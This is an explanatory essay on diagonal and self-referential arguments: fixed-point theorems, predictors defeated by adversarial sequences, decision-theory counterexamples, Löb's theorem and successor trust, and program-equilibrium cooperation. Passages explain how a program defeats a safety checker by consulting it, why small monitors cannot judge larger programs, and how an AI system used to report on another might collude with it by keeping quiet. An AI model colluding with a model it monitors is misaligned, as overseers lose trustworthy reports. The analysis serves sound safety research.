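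To give a program access to its own text, let $h(x)$ be a program that stores the text $x$ under the name `me` and then runs any code its designer chooses. The program $n$ then behaves as if its own text were stored under `me`. For example, it could run Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper on `me`, open the safe if the gatekeeper approves, and otherwise stop. A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program must reject this one, so the program stops without opening the safe, and the gatekeeper has rejected a safe program. Rice's theorem also has a proof of this kind, in which a program runs a checker on itself to test for some property and then behaves contrary to the result.

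### The pattern behind the proofs

In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere used category theory to show that many of these arguments have the same structure. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates the result with ordinary sets and functions.

Imagine a table whose rows and columns both stand for the members of a set $A$, and whose entries come from a set $Y$. Write $f(a,b)$ for the entry in column $a$ of row $b$. Take any map $\alpha$ from $Y$ to itself, and apply it along the diagonal to get a new function, $g(a)=\alpha(f(a,a))$. If $g$ is already in the table as row $b$, then in column $b$

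$$f(b,b)=g(b)=\alpha(f(b,b)),$$

so $\alpha$ leaves the value $f(b,b)$ unchanged. Such a value is a fixed point of $\alpha$. Therefore, if every function from $A$ to $Y$ appears as a row, every map from $Y$ to itself has a fixed point. Negation, which swaps "yes" and "no", has none, so a table of yes-or-no entries always leaves out some function.

| Proof | Members of $A$ | Entry in column $a$ of row $b$ | Result |
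|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor | Whole numbers | Whether $a$ belongs to set number $b$ on a list | The list omits the set of numbers $a$ that don't belong to set number $a$ |
| Turing | Programs | Whether $b$ halts on the text of $a$ | No program halts on exactly those programs that don't halt on their own text |
| Gödel | Formulas with one blank | The sentence made by putting the code number of $a$ into the blank in $b$ | Some sentence is equivalent to the statement that it has no proof |

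Gödel's proof uses the pattern in the other direction. Its table contains sentences, and $\alpha$ turns each sentence into the statement that the sentence has no proof. A formal theory with enough arithmetic can express this, so $g$ is one of the rows and $\alpha$ has a fixed point, which is a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to "this sentence has no proof". If the theory could prove that sentence, it could prove both that the sentence has a proof and that it has none. A consistent theory therefore can't prove it.

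Kleene's theorem also produces a fixed point. The entries are now the behaviours of programs, and the map is the rewriting rule $h$. Even the rule "run the program and reverse its answer" has a fixed point: a program that never answers, since there is no answer to reverse.

Adding a third value such as "meaningless" doesn't remove the difficulty. As Yanofsky notes, a map can send "true" to "false" and both other values to "true", so that no value maps to itself. The altered entries don't have to be on the diagonal either. In the four-program table, we could flip A's entry for B, B's for C, C's for D and D's for A. This gives 1, 1, 0, 1, which also differs from every row. The argument needs only one altered entry per row, and Yanofsky leaves open whether self-reference plays a role in it.

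### Sequences that defeat a predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains that Putnam took Carnap to be trying to specify a "universal learning machine". Such a machine should be able to run on a computer and should eventually detect every pattern that a computer can generate. Putnam proved that no method meets both conditions.

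For a predictor $p$ that guesses the next bit of a sequence, the failing case is the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the guess:

$$x_{t+1}=1-p(x_1\ldots x_t).$$

Suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. It starts with 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0, which creates another tie. The sequence keeps alternating between 1 and 0, and the predictor is wrong every time even though the pattern is simple. A predictor that starts with 0 and then guesses the opposite of the last bit would get every bit of this sequence right after the first, but it would be wrong every time on a sequence of all 1s. The construction also works against predictors that give probabilities.

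Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because no computer can run it. A practical version has to stop calculating at some point and guess. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor with a failing sequence of its own. Giving predictors access to a device that solves the halting problem doesn't help either, because the same argument applies to predictors that use the device.

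Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, measured how complicated these sequences are. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Write $K(p)$ for the Kolmogorov complexity of the predictor and $\omega_p$ for the sequence that always contradicts it. A program for $\omega_p$ needs only the predictor's code and a few extra lines to run it and flip each guess, so

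$$K(\omega_p)\le K(p)+c,$$

where the constant $c$ is the same for every predictor.

It also follows that a predictor that learns *every* sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. If $p$ learns every sequence with complexity up to $n$, then $\omega_p$, which $p$ fails to learn, must have complexity greater than $n$. By the inequality above, $K(p)$ must then be greater than $n-c$. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however long and random the beginning.

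Such predictors do exist. A predictor only needs to store the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that generate endless sequences, which takes slightly more than $n$ bits. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits until that many have produced the next bit, then copies one that agrees with the data so far. However, no general method can compute the stored number.

Legg also proves that mathematics can't identify these predictors once $n$ is large enough. If a consistent formal theory could prove that a certain predictor learns every sequence with complexity up to $n$, a short program could search for the proof and output the predictor. The predictor would then have a description much shorter than $n$ bits, which the lower limit rules out. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible at an $n$ of around 1,000, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become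 mainly experimental.

### Decision problems aimed at one rule

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) constructs a similar failing case for any rule X that tells an agent what to choose. The agent can take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and contains $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows this.

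If X recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If X permits either box, the opaque box is empty, so followers who take it get nothing. So following X doesn't guarantee doing as well as everyone else. Adding an exception to X for this problem creates a new rule, which has a failing case of its own.

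In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) accept that no decision theory does best in every setting, but hope that one may do at least as well as its rivals in all "fair" problems. They regard Newcomb's problem as fair. In it, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

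Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already settled. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, and agents who follow it usually get the million. It tells the agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside the predictor's calculation.

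Arbital's *Fair problem class* defines a fair problem as one where the payoffs depend on an agent's choices and policies, but not directly on its algorithm. A problem is unfair if it rewards an agent for choosing X over Y only when the agent did so because X comes first alphabetically. A problem is also unfair if it punishes people for their beliefs about decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) gives the example of a government that tortures everyone who accepts functional decision theory. A reply points out that a government could do the same to the followers of any theory.

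Skalse's problem is harder to exclude because it is fair by Arbital's definition. The opaque box has the same contents whoever is choosing, and the payoff depends only on which box the agent takes. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows functional decision theory. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, who follows causal decision theory, might win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a game that punishes acting like Carl.

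In the corresponding version of Skalse's problem, the opaque box would be empty whenever the chooser's *own* rule permits taking it. Nobody following their own rule could get more than $1,000, and a rule that recommends the transparent box would do as well as any other. This translation works because Skalse specifies which rule the problem targets. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know how to translate unfair problems in general.

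The LessWrong forum post *LDT and everything else can be irrational* shows why a general method matters. In its example game, two players each name a whole number of dollars. Both get what they asked for if the total is at most ten, and otherwise they get nothing. By symmetry, two copies of the same agent can average at most $5 each. But if one player is a rock with "$9" painted on it, the agent's best response is to ask for $1, so the rock gets $9. A commenter objected that the game is unfair because the agent gives in to a natural rock but not to an agent that has turned itself into one. The poster replied that treating games against another follower of one's own theory as unfair would exclude a quite reasonable problem from the class of fair ones.

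Philosophers have objected that the idea of fairness favours the theory it is meant to test. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, notes that causal decision theorists can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect. He sees no independent standard of fairness by which functional decision theory always does best. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, adds that Yudkowsky and Soares can neither define the class of fair problems nor explain why it is interesting. He also argues that the best rule for an agent depends on what the world is like.

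In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski proposes a more precise standard. A decision problem should specify how agents get into the situation, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected payoff before the agent learns anything about its own case. This standard is clear for one-player games, but Demski says it doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about the results of computations. Skalse's problem depends on what X recommends, which is the result of a computation, so the standard doesn't yet settle it.

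Skalse considers two other replies. One is that followers of different rules face different problems, because agents that know their own rules can work out what they will do, and so have different beliefs. But then followers of different theories who know their own theories wouldn't face the same problem in Newcomb's case either, so their winnings there couldn't be compared. The other reply is that X is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would otherwise get nothing. That seems sensible, but an agent following a different rule is then equally right to take the $2,000, so what is rational would depend on which rule the agent already follows.

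### What simplicity does not exclude

Arguments from simplicity are a good reply to the no-free-lunch theorems, which average mostly over noise. They are less effective here, because a sequence built to contradict a predictor is almost as simple as the predictor itself. If the predictor's shortest program is 10,000 bits long, the first million bits of the sequence can be described in only slightly more than 10,000 bits.

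Considering only environments with complexity up to $n$ therefore doesn't exclude the failing sequence if $n$ is at least $K(p)+c$. A predictor much more complex than its environment might be safe. But a predictor with billions of trained parameters can still have a short program if it starts with an untrained network and trains it on each new bit, because all its data comes from the sequence. Its failing sequence is almost as simple as that program. The same is true of Skalse's boxes, which require only a way of computing what X recommends.

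Limiting how long the environment may take to compute each bit helps only if the predictor has far more time. Legg describes a simple predictor that learns every sequence whose $n$th bit, from some point on, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. To make a guess after $n$ bits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps. After 100 bits, this takes up to about $6\times10^{60}$ steps. If a predictor is fast enough to use, a computer can generate the sequence it fails on almost as quickly as the predictor makes its guesses.

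The failing sequence has a short description because that description can include the predictor's own program. An opponent with a copy of the program could generate the sequence by running it and outputting the opposite of each prediction. Weather records may be just as compressible, but the weather doesn't respond to forecasts this way.

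## When a real system can meet a self-referential case

A case that does the opposite of what a method predicts needs access to the method, as code or as a service it can query. It also needs enough computing time to get the method's answer and act on it. A person or process has to write or select such a case, because random programs almost never have this form.

| Setting | Access to the method | Computing time | Source of the failing case |
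|---|---|---|---|
| Test problems older than the method | None | Makes no difference | None |
| A market of competing agents | Usually partial: rivals see trades, not code | Rivals may have about as much as each other | Traders profit from predictable rivals |
| A system judging its own successor | Complete, if the system can read its own code | The successor may have more | The successor contains the method that judges it |

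Test problems can't depend on a method that didn't exist when people wrote them. But anyone can copy a published safety test into a program that runs the test on itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts.

A self-referential case can arise in a market without anyone building it on purpose. If a trader always buys on Mondays, rivals will raise their prices on Mondays, though they can exploit only the habits they can infer from the trades. A system that judges its successor can face a self-referential case without any rivals, because a question about the successor is partly a question about the system's own reasoning.

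### Why a checker needs as much time as the program

If programs may run for at most $T$ steps, one run shows whether a program opens the safe in that time. Checking secrecy takes two runs, one for each secret, and checking that a program answers $N$ customers takes $N$ runs.

Pérez-Acle's proof that an always-correct checker can't be much faster than this uses the program that asks the checker about itself and does the opposite. If the checker answers while the program still has time to act, its answer is wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore be so slow on this program that the program runs out of time first. If the checker takes $t$ steps, and running it inside another program multiplies its cost by at most a constant $c$, then

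$$c\,(t+\ell)\ \ge\ T-c_0,$$

where $c_0$ is the few steps the program needs to act, and $\ell$ is the length of the checker's input, which grows only with the logarithm of $T$. With $c=10$ and a limit of a million steps, the checker needs about 100,000 steps.

Pérez-Acle also wrote a generator that takes a gatekeeper's code and produces a program meant to defeat it. He tried it on eight gatekeepers, with limits that doubled from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that simulated programs for the full $T$ steps judged its own adversary correctly, at every limit. Its adversary was still waiting for the verdict when time ran out, so the safe stayed shut.

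The other seven gatekeepers were wrong every time. One simulated half the allowed steps, so its adversary could still open the safe at step $T/2+3$. Another simulated $\sqrt T$ steps. The rest searched the text for the forbidden command, classified programs by length, tossed a coin, approved everything or rejected everything.

In practice, a fast checker has to make some mistakes or sometimes give no answer. The eBPF verifier, for example, rejects some safe programs. A checker that is always right about programs with $m$ bits of memory also needs roughly $m$ bits or more itself, so a small monitor can't be right about everything a much larger program might do. But a checker with more time and memory than the program it judges can avoid the self-referential case, because the program can't run the checker to completion.

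The coin-tossing gatekeeper presumably failed because the simulations were deterministic, which let its adversary reproduce the tosses. A gatekeeper with a private coin would be right about half the time, and even without a time limit it couldn't do much better on every program. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomised checker were right at least two-thirds of the time on every program, an ordinary program could work out the checker's more likely answer each time and never be wrong.

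### Answering at random

Randomness is more useful when the question is about probabilities. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If each could predict the other, the player about to lose would always switch, so no pair of choices would be stable. If they try to predict by simulating each other, neither simulation finishes.

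Fallenstein and colleagues imagine an oracle, a device that answers questions ordinary programs cannot. Given a program $M$ and a number $p$, the oracle $O(M,p)$ must answer 1 if $M$ outputs 1 with probability above $p$, and 0 if the probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. The program $M$ can itself toss coins and consult the oracle.

Now take a program that asks the oracle about itself and returns the opposite:

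$$M = 1-O(M,\,0.5).$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer 1, making $q=1$ and $1-q=0$, a contradiction. If $1-q$ were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer 0, making $1-q=1$, also a contradiction. The only consistent value is $q=0.5$, so $M$ also outputs 1 with probability 0.5. The oracle still gives definite answers to other questions about $M$. For example, it always answers 1 when asked whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability above 0.4.

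Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all programs that output 0 or 1 and are certain to halt. They also show that agents that use it to choose their best action play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, for example, each agent plays heads half the time.

No ordinary program can replace the oracle. If one could, $M$ could calculate the oracle's odds instead of querying it once, and then return the opposite of the more likely answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gets closer to something a computer could run. It constructs strategies that are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when they have settled.

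### A sentence about its own price

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that a computer can in principle run to assign a probability to every mathematical statement and revise these probabilities each day. The probabilities work like market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent. The method simulates traders and sets prices so that no reasonably fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

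For each day $n$, consider the sentence "on day $n$, this sentence's price will be below 80 cents". Traders would buy at 60 cents, because the sentence would be true and a share would be worth $1, and sell at 90 cents, because it would be false and a share would be worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-$n$ price approaches 80 cents as $n$ grows, getting so close that fast traders can't tell which side of 80 cents it is on. The proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80 per cent.

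This works because traders must adjust their orders smoothly as the price changes. They can't switch from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, so there is always a price at which they stop trading. A trader with enough computing time to calculate the exact price would know whether the sentence was true, but the guarantee covers only fast traders.

The difficulty returns because a gatekeeper has to turn probabilities into verdicts. Suppose it approves any program whose assigned probability of opening the safe is below 1 per cent. Each day someone submits a program that computes the gatekeeper's verdict on itself, opens the safe if approved, and leaves it shut otherwise. By the theorem, the probabilities approach 1 per cent, and the share of these programs that open the safe keeps returning to about one in a hundred. The probabilities therefore look accurate, even though the gatekeeper approves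 exactly the programs that open the safe.

The method does better with programs that don't consult it. If a fast procedure lists programs that all halt, the method learns to assign, by day $n$, a probability near 1 that the $n$th program halts, even if running that program would take far longer. However, Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses computing time inefficiently and its guarantees cover only its eventual behavior.

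### Löb's theorem and trusting a successor

A system that rewrites itself may hand over to a successor that uses the same rules of proof. Suppose the successor will act only after proving that its action keeps the safe shut. To approve the successor in advance, the system has to show that anything the successor proves about the safe is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that this is much harder than confirming a single decision, because it covers every judgement the successor might make.

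Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to any rules of proof that include Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The formula $\Box C$ means "the rules can prove $C$". If the rules can prove $\Box C\to C$ ("if $C$ has a proof, then $C$ is true"), they can also prove $C$.

The proof uses a sentence $\Psi$ that says "if this sentence has a proof, then $C$", so $\Psi$ is equivalent to $\Box\Psi\to C$. The rules can then reason as follows:

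1. Suppose $\Psi$ has a proof. Then $\Box\Psi\to C$ has a proof, and so does $\Box\Psi$, because the rules can verify the proof of $\Psi$. Combining them gives a proof of $C$. So $\Box\Psi\to\Box C$.
2. By assumption, $\Box C\to C$. Therefore $\Box\Psi\to C$.
3. This is equivalent to $\Psi$, so the rules have now proved $\Psi$.
4. Since $\Psi$ has a proof, $\Box\Psi$ is true, and $C$ follows from step 2.

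The system can therefore prove "if my successor proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions it can already prove safe itself. It would have to prove the successor's actions safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

One way round this is to give the successor weaker rules. Call Peano arithmetic level 0, and let each higher level add an axiom that the level below is consistent. A system at level 10 can trust a level-9 proof that a program never opens the safe. If the program did open it, level 9 could also prove that by tracing the program's steps, so level 9 would be inconsistent, which level 10's axiom rules out. But the system can't show that level-10 proofs are trustworthy too, so each successor has to be at a lower level, and after ten handovers only Peano arithmetic is left. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls this need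 for ever weaker theories the "Löbian obstacle" and cites work on it by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

The obstacle also arises outside formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves. These logics assume that an agent knows every theorem, draws the consequences of what it knows, and knows that it knows what it does. The proof above relies on the same properties of provability. The paper offers two alternative logics that avoid the problem.

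Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. Garrabrant and colleagues' method also gives a rough form of self-trust. If the method learns that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95 per cent, it assigns at least about 95 per cent now. But this is trust in the same method after more computation, and it might not be justified for a redesigned successor.

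Löb's theorem restricts only systems that require proof. Developers who test a new version and adopt it if it does well avoid this restriction, but they lack the guarantee that a proof would provide.

### Programs that prove they will cooperate

Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect. The prediction can change if the players are programs that read each other's code before choosing.

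A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would stop cooperating with a copy if someone added a comment to that copy's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. If its proof rules are sound, no opponent can exploit it.

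When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to commit first. Let $A$ mean that the first cooperates and $B$ that the second does. From their code, $\Box A\to B$ and $\Box B\to A$. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" would contain a proof of each, so

$$\Box(A\wedge B)\to(A\wedge B).$$

By Löb's theorem, "$A$ and $B$" then has a proof. Both programs find one and cooperate. They can do this even if they are written in different programming languages.

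FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when defecting would get it 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

FairBot's search for a proof may never end, so a real program would need a limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers FairBots that look only for proofs of up to $k$ characters. He proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate with each other once $k$ is large enough. If $k$ is too small for any proof, they both defect. Many people would expect both searches to reach the limit and both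 programs to defect even when $k$ is large. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists faced this question without hints, and that all of them got it wrong at first.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied this limited FairBot playing against its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. They proved that FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates, and checked the result in Lean. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof about one program gives an equally long proof about the other, so the two programs' proof searches either both succeed or both fail. In both cases, the programs make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

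### Language models that read each other's code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can understand such programs. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time when the strategies had uninformative class names, and 84.2 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. The models were less accurate on strategies that involved chance.

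In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other. After each match of ten rounds, the models could read the opponent's program and rewrite their own. The programs could also inspect the opponent's code during play. They inspected it most in the first match and much less afterwards, relying instead on how the opponent had behaved. The models kept adapting between matches, and only 9.9 per cent of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

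Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types of player spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative populations and deceptive populations were both stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, players instructed only to maximise their score took over. None of these programs used formal proofs, and repeated play can sustain cooperation without anyone reading code, so the experiment provides little evidence about FairBot's kind of cooperation in a single round.

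Cooperation between programs can be undesirable. If developers use one AI system to report on another, both systems may do better by keeping quiet, which amounts to collusion. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about each other. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the other can observe, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In simulations with a fixed library of programs, cooperation became more common as the programs learned more about each other. Developers who want to prevent collusion may therefore have a reason to limit what their systems can find out about one another.

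## Proofs that human-level AI is intractable and that language models must hallucinate

A theorem about what a model can learn from data has to assume something about where the data come from. This assumption matters a great deal in recent proofs that machines can't learn to think like people, and in proofs that language models will always hallucinate.

### Dr. Ingenia's learning problem

Nobody can build human-like or human-level AI by machine learning in a realistic amount of time, according to van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs of a situation $s$ and something a person might do in it, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$. Each situation is a string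 of $n$ bits. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the ones a person might show in situation $s$. Ingenia has to find a program $A$, no longer than a given limit, for which

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal D_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some power of $1/n$. If people would do only one of 16 possible things in each situation, random choice succeeds 6.25 per cent of the time. With a margin of $1/n$ and situations of 1,000 bits, a program that succeeded 6.35 per cent of the time would be good enough. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program reliably, because its chance of finding one only has to meet a similarly low standard.

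By the theorem, this problem is intractable, meaning no method solves it in time that grows only as a power of $n$. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on the unproven but widely believed assumption that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-hard problems.

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives random samples, each a string of $n$ bits with a label, 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to determine which. A 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that telling these cases apart is intractable.

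Suppose Ingenia had a fast method. We could give it these samples, treating each string as a "situation" and each label as a "behaviour", test the resulting program on new samples, and repeat this several times. If any of the programs clearly beat coin-tossing, the labels must be predictable, and if none did, they almost certainly aren't. A fast method for Ingenia's problem would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.

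Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it seems. They conclude the same about open-ended abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to build the pieces and fit them together would be a fast way to build the whole.

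### Whose behaviour the data describe

The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance don't have to come from people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of what people do in various situations when Ingenia's problem is described, but any distribution from which a computer can sample quickly in the proof. A method might learn well from human data and still not help with Perfect-vs-Chance, because it could fail on other data.

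Guerzhoy points out that replacing human behaviour with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, would leave the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that nobody can train a machine to label those photographs, though neural networks have labelled them well since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. Yudkowsky's test from human intelligence also checks whether a proof would rule out something known to be possible.

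If $\mathcal D$ can be any such distribution, the theorem is about learning in general. For every fast learning method, there is some distribution on which it fails, even though a short, fast program would do well there. Computer scientists have known this kind of result since the 1980s. In cryptography, for example, a program that contains the key can compute each output quickly, but someone who sees only past inputs and outputs can't predict the next one.

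Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem doesn't give a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, because it requires Ingenia's method to work on every distribution, which makes Ingenia's task harder than the real one in that respect. They regard the theorem as a lower limit because real engineers have messier data and fewer methods than Ingenia.

One possible defence is that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and its first author, Iris van Rooij, imply that this restriction is significant. He replies that the restriction excludes very little, since it still allows distributions full of ungrammatical strings that no person would write.

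Another defence might be that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including cryptographic ones, so human behaviour already contains the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become much easier if the data include these written steps. Without them, some behaviour does become unpredictable, such as the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret list of random digits, but nobody would expect an AI system or another person to predict those messages.

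Guerzhoy acknowledges not having shown that machines can learn human behaviour. A proof that they can't would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and would also have to cover learners whose inductive biases happen to suit that behaviour.

Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from human origins in a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened or P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. This argument seems too strong, because intractability concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, whereas evolution had to succeed at only one size and had billions of years to do it. Evolution also didn't learn from samples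 of human behaviour, so its success is little evidence about whether Ingenia's problem is tractable.

### What AI systems did in 2026

In November 2026, a research system running a non-public Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. In December, Anthropic posted a counterexample by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras described it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

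Neither result contradicts the theorem, because its hard distributions need not have anything to do with mathematicians. But both results are strong evidence against the conclusion that trained systems can't come close to human ability in reasoning or problem-solving.

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that these systems still don't behave like people. That may be true, but their abstract refers to "human(-like or -level)" cognition, while their formal problem covers only the human-like part, whether a program does something a person might do. A machine that settles a question no mathematician could settle may even fail that test, since its answer isn't typical human behaviour.

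Their claim that existing systems fail to meet the theorem's low standard is harder to defend. A language model predicts the next word of a newspaper article far better than random guessing would. Strictly speaking, the standard concerns what happens as $n$ grows, so no experiment with one system could show whether that system meets it.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give a different argument that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that models can't cope with the open-ended environments people live in. They discount rising benchmark scores because of flawed tests, test questions that leak into training data, and developers who optimise for the tests. Leaked answers can't explain how a model solves an open mathematical problem, since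 nobody had an answer to leak. But a mathematical proof has fixed rules and a definite end, so solving open problems is only weak evidence that models can cope with open-ended environments.

### Why hard problems are often easy in practice

Guerzhoy compares the intractability argument to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because the general satisfiability problem, which includes 3-SAT, is NP-complete. But a computer can solve the puzzle quickly if every clause in it has only two parts.

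The simplex method, which almost always works quickly despite its exponential worst case, is the standard example of the difference. It handles planning problems where the goal and the limits are all linear. The allowed plans form a solid with flat sides, and the method moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the goal as it goes. Here is a small problem of the type that Klee and Minty constructed, where no variable may be negative:

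$$\text{maximise } 100x_1+10x_2+x_3\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{aligned}x_1&\le 1\\ 20x_1+x_2&\le 100\\ 200x_1+20x_2+x_3&\le 10{,}000\end{aligned}$$

The best corner is $(0,0,10{,}000)$, which is one edge away from the starting corner $(0,0,0)$. But the original rule for choosing an edge picks the variable that improves the goal fastest per unit, which at the start is $x_1$. The method then visits all eight corners and reaches the best one last. With 50 variables, the method visits all $2^{50}$ corners, about a quadrillion.

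In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation of why users hardly ever meet such cases. In their smoothed analysis, an opponent chooses the worst problem possible, and then every number in it changes by a small random amount. Scale the problem $x$ so that its size is at most 1, and write $T(x)$ for the number of steps the method takes on it. Let $g$ be a list of independent draws from a normal distribution, and let $\sigma$ set the size of the changes. The smoothed cost is

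$$\max_x\ \mathbb E_g\big[T(x+\sigma g)\big].$$

With $\sigma=0$ this is the ordinary worst case. If $\sigma$ is very large, the noise outweighs the opponent's choice and the result is close to an average over random problems. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, the smoothed running time grows only as a power of the number of variables, the number of constraints and $1/\sigma$. A small random change to a hard problem therefore nearly always produces an easier one. Real planning problems already include small changes of this kind, because their prices and measurements contain errors.

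This is more convincing than an average over random problems, because the opponent can start from any problem, including one with realistic structure. But it doesn't cover an opponent who can set the exact numbers after the noise is added, or problems that have no noise.

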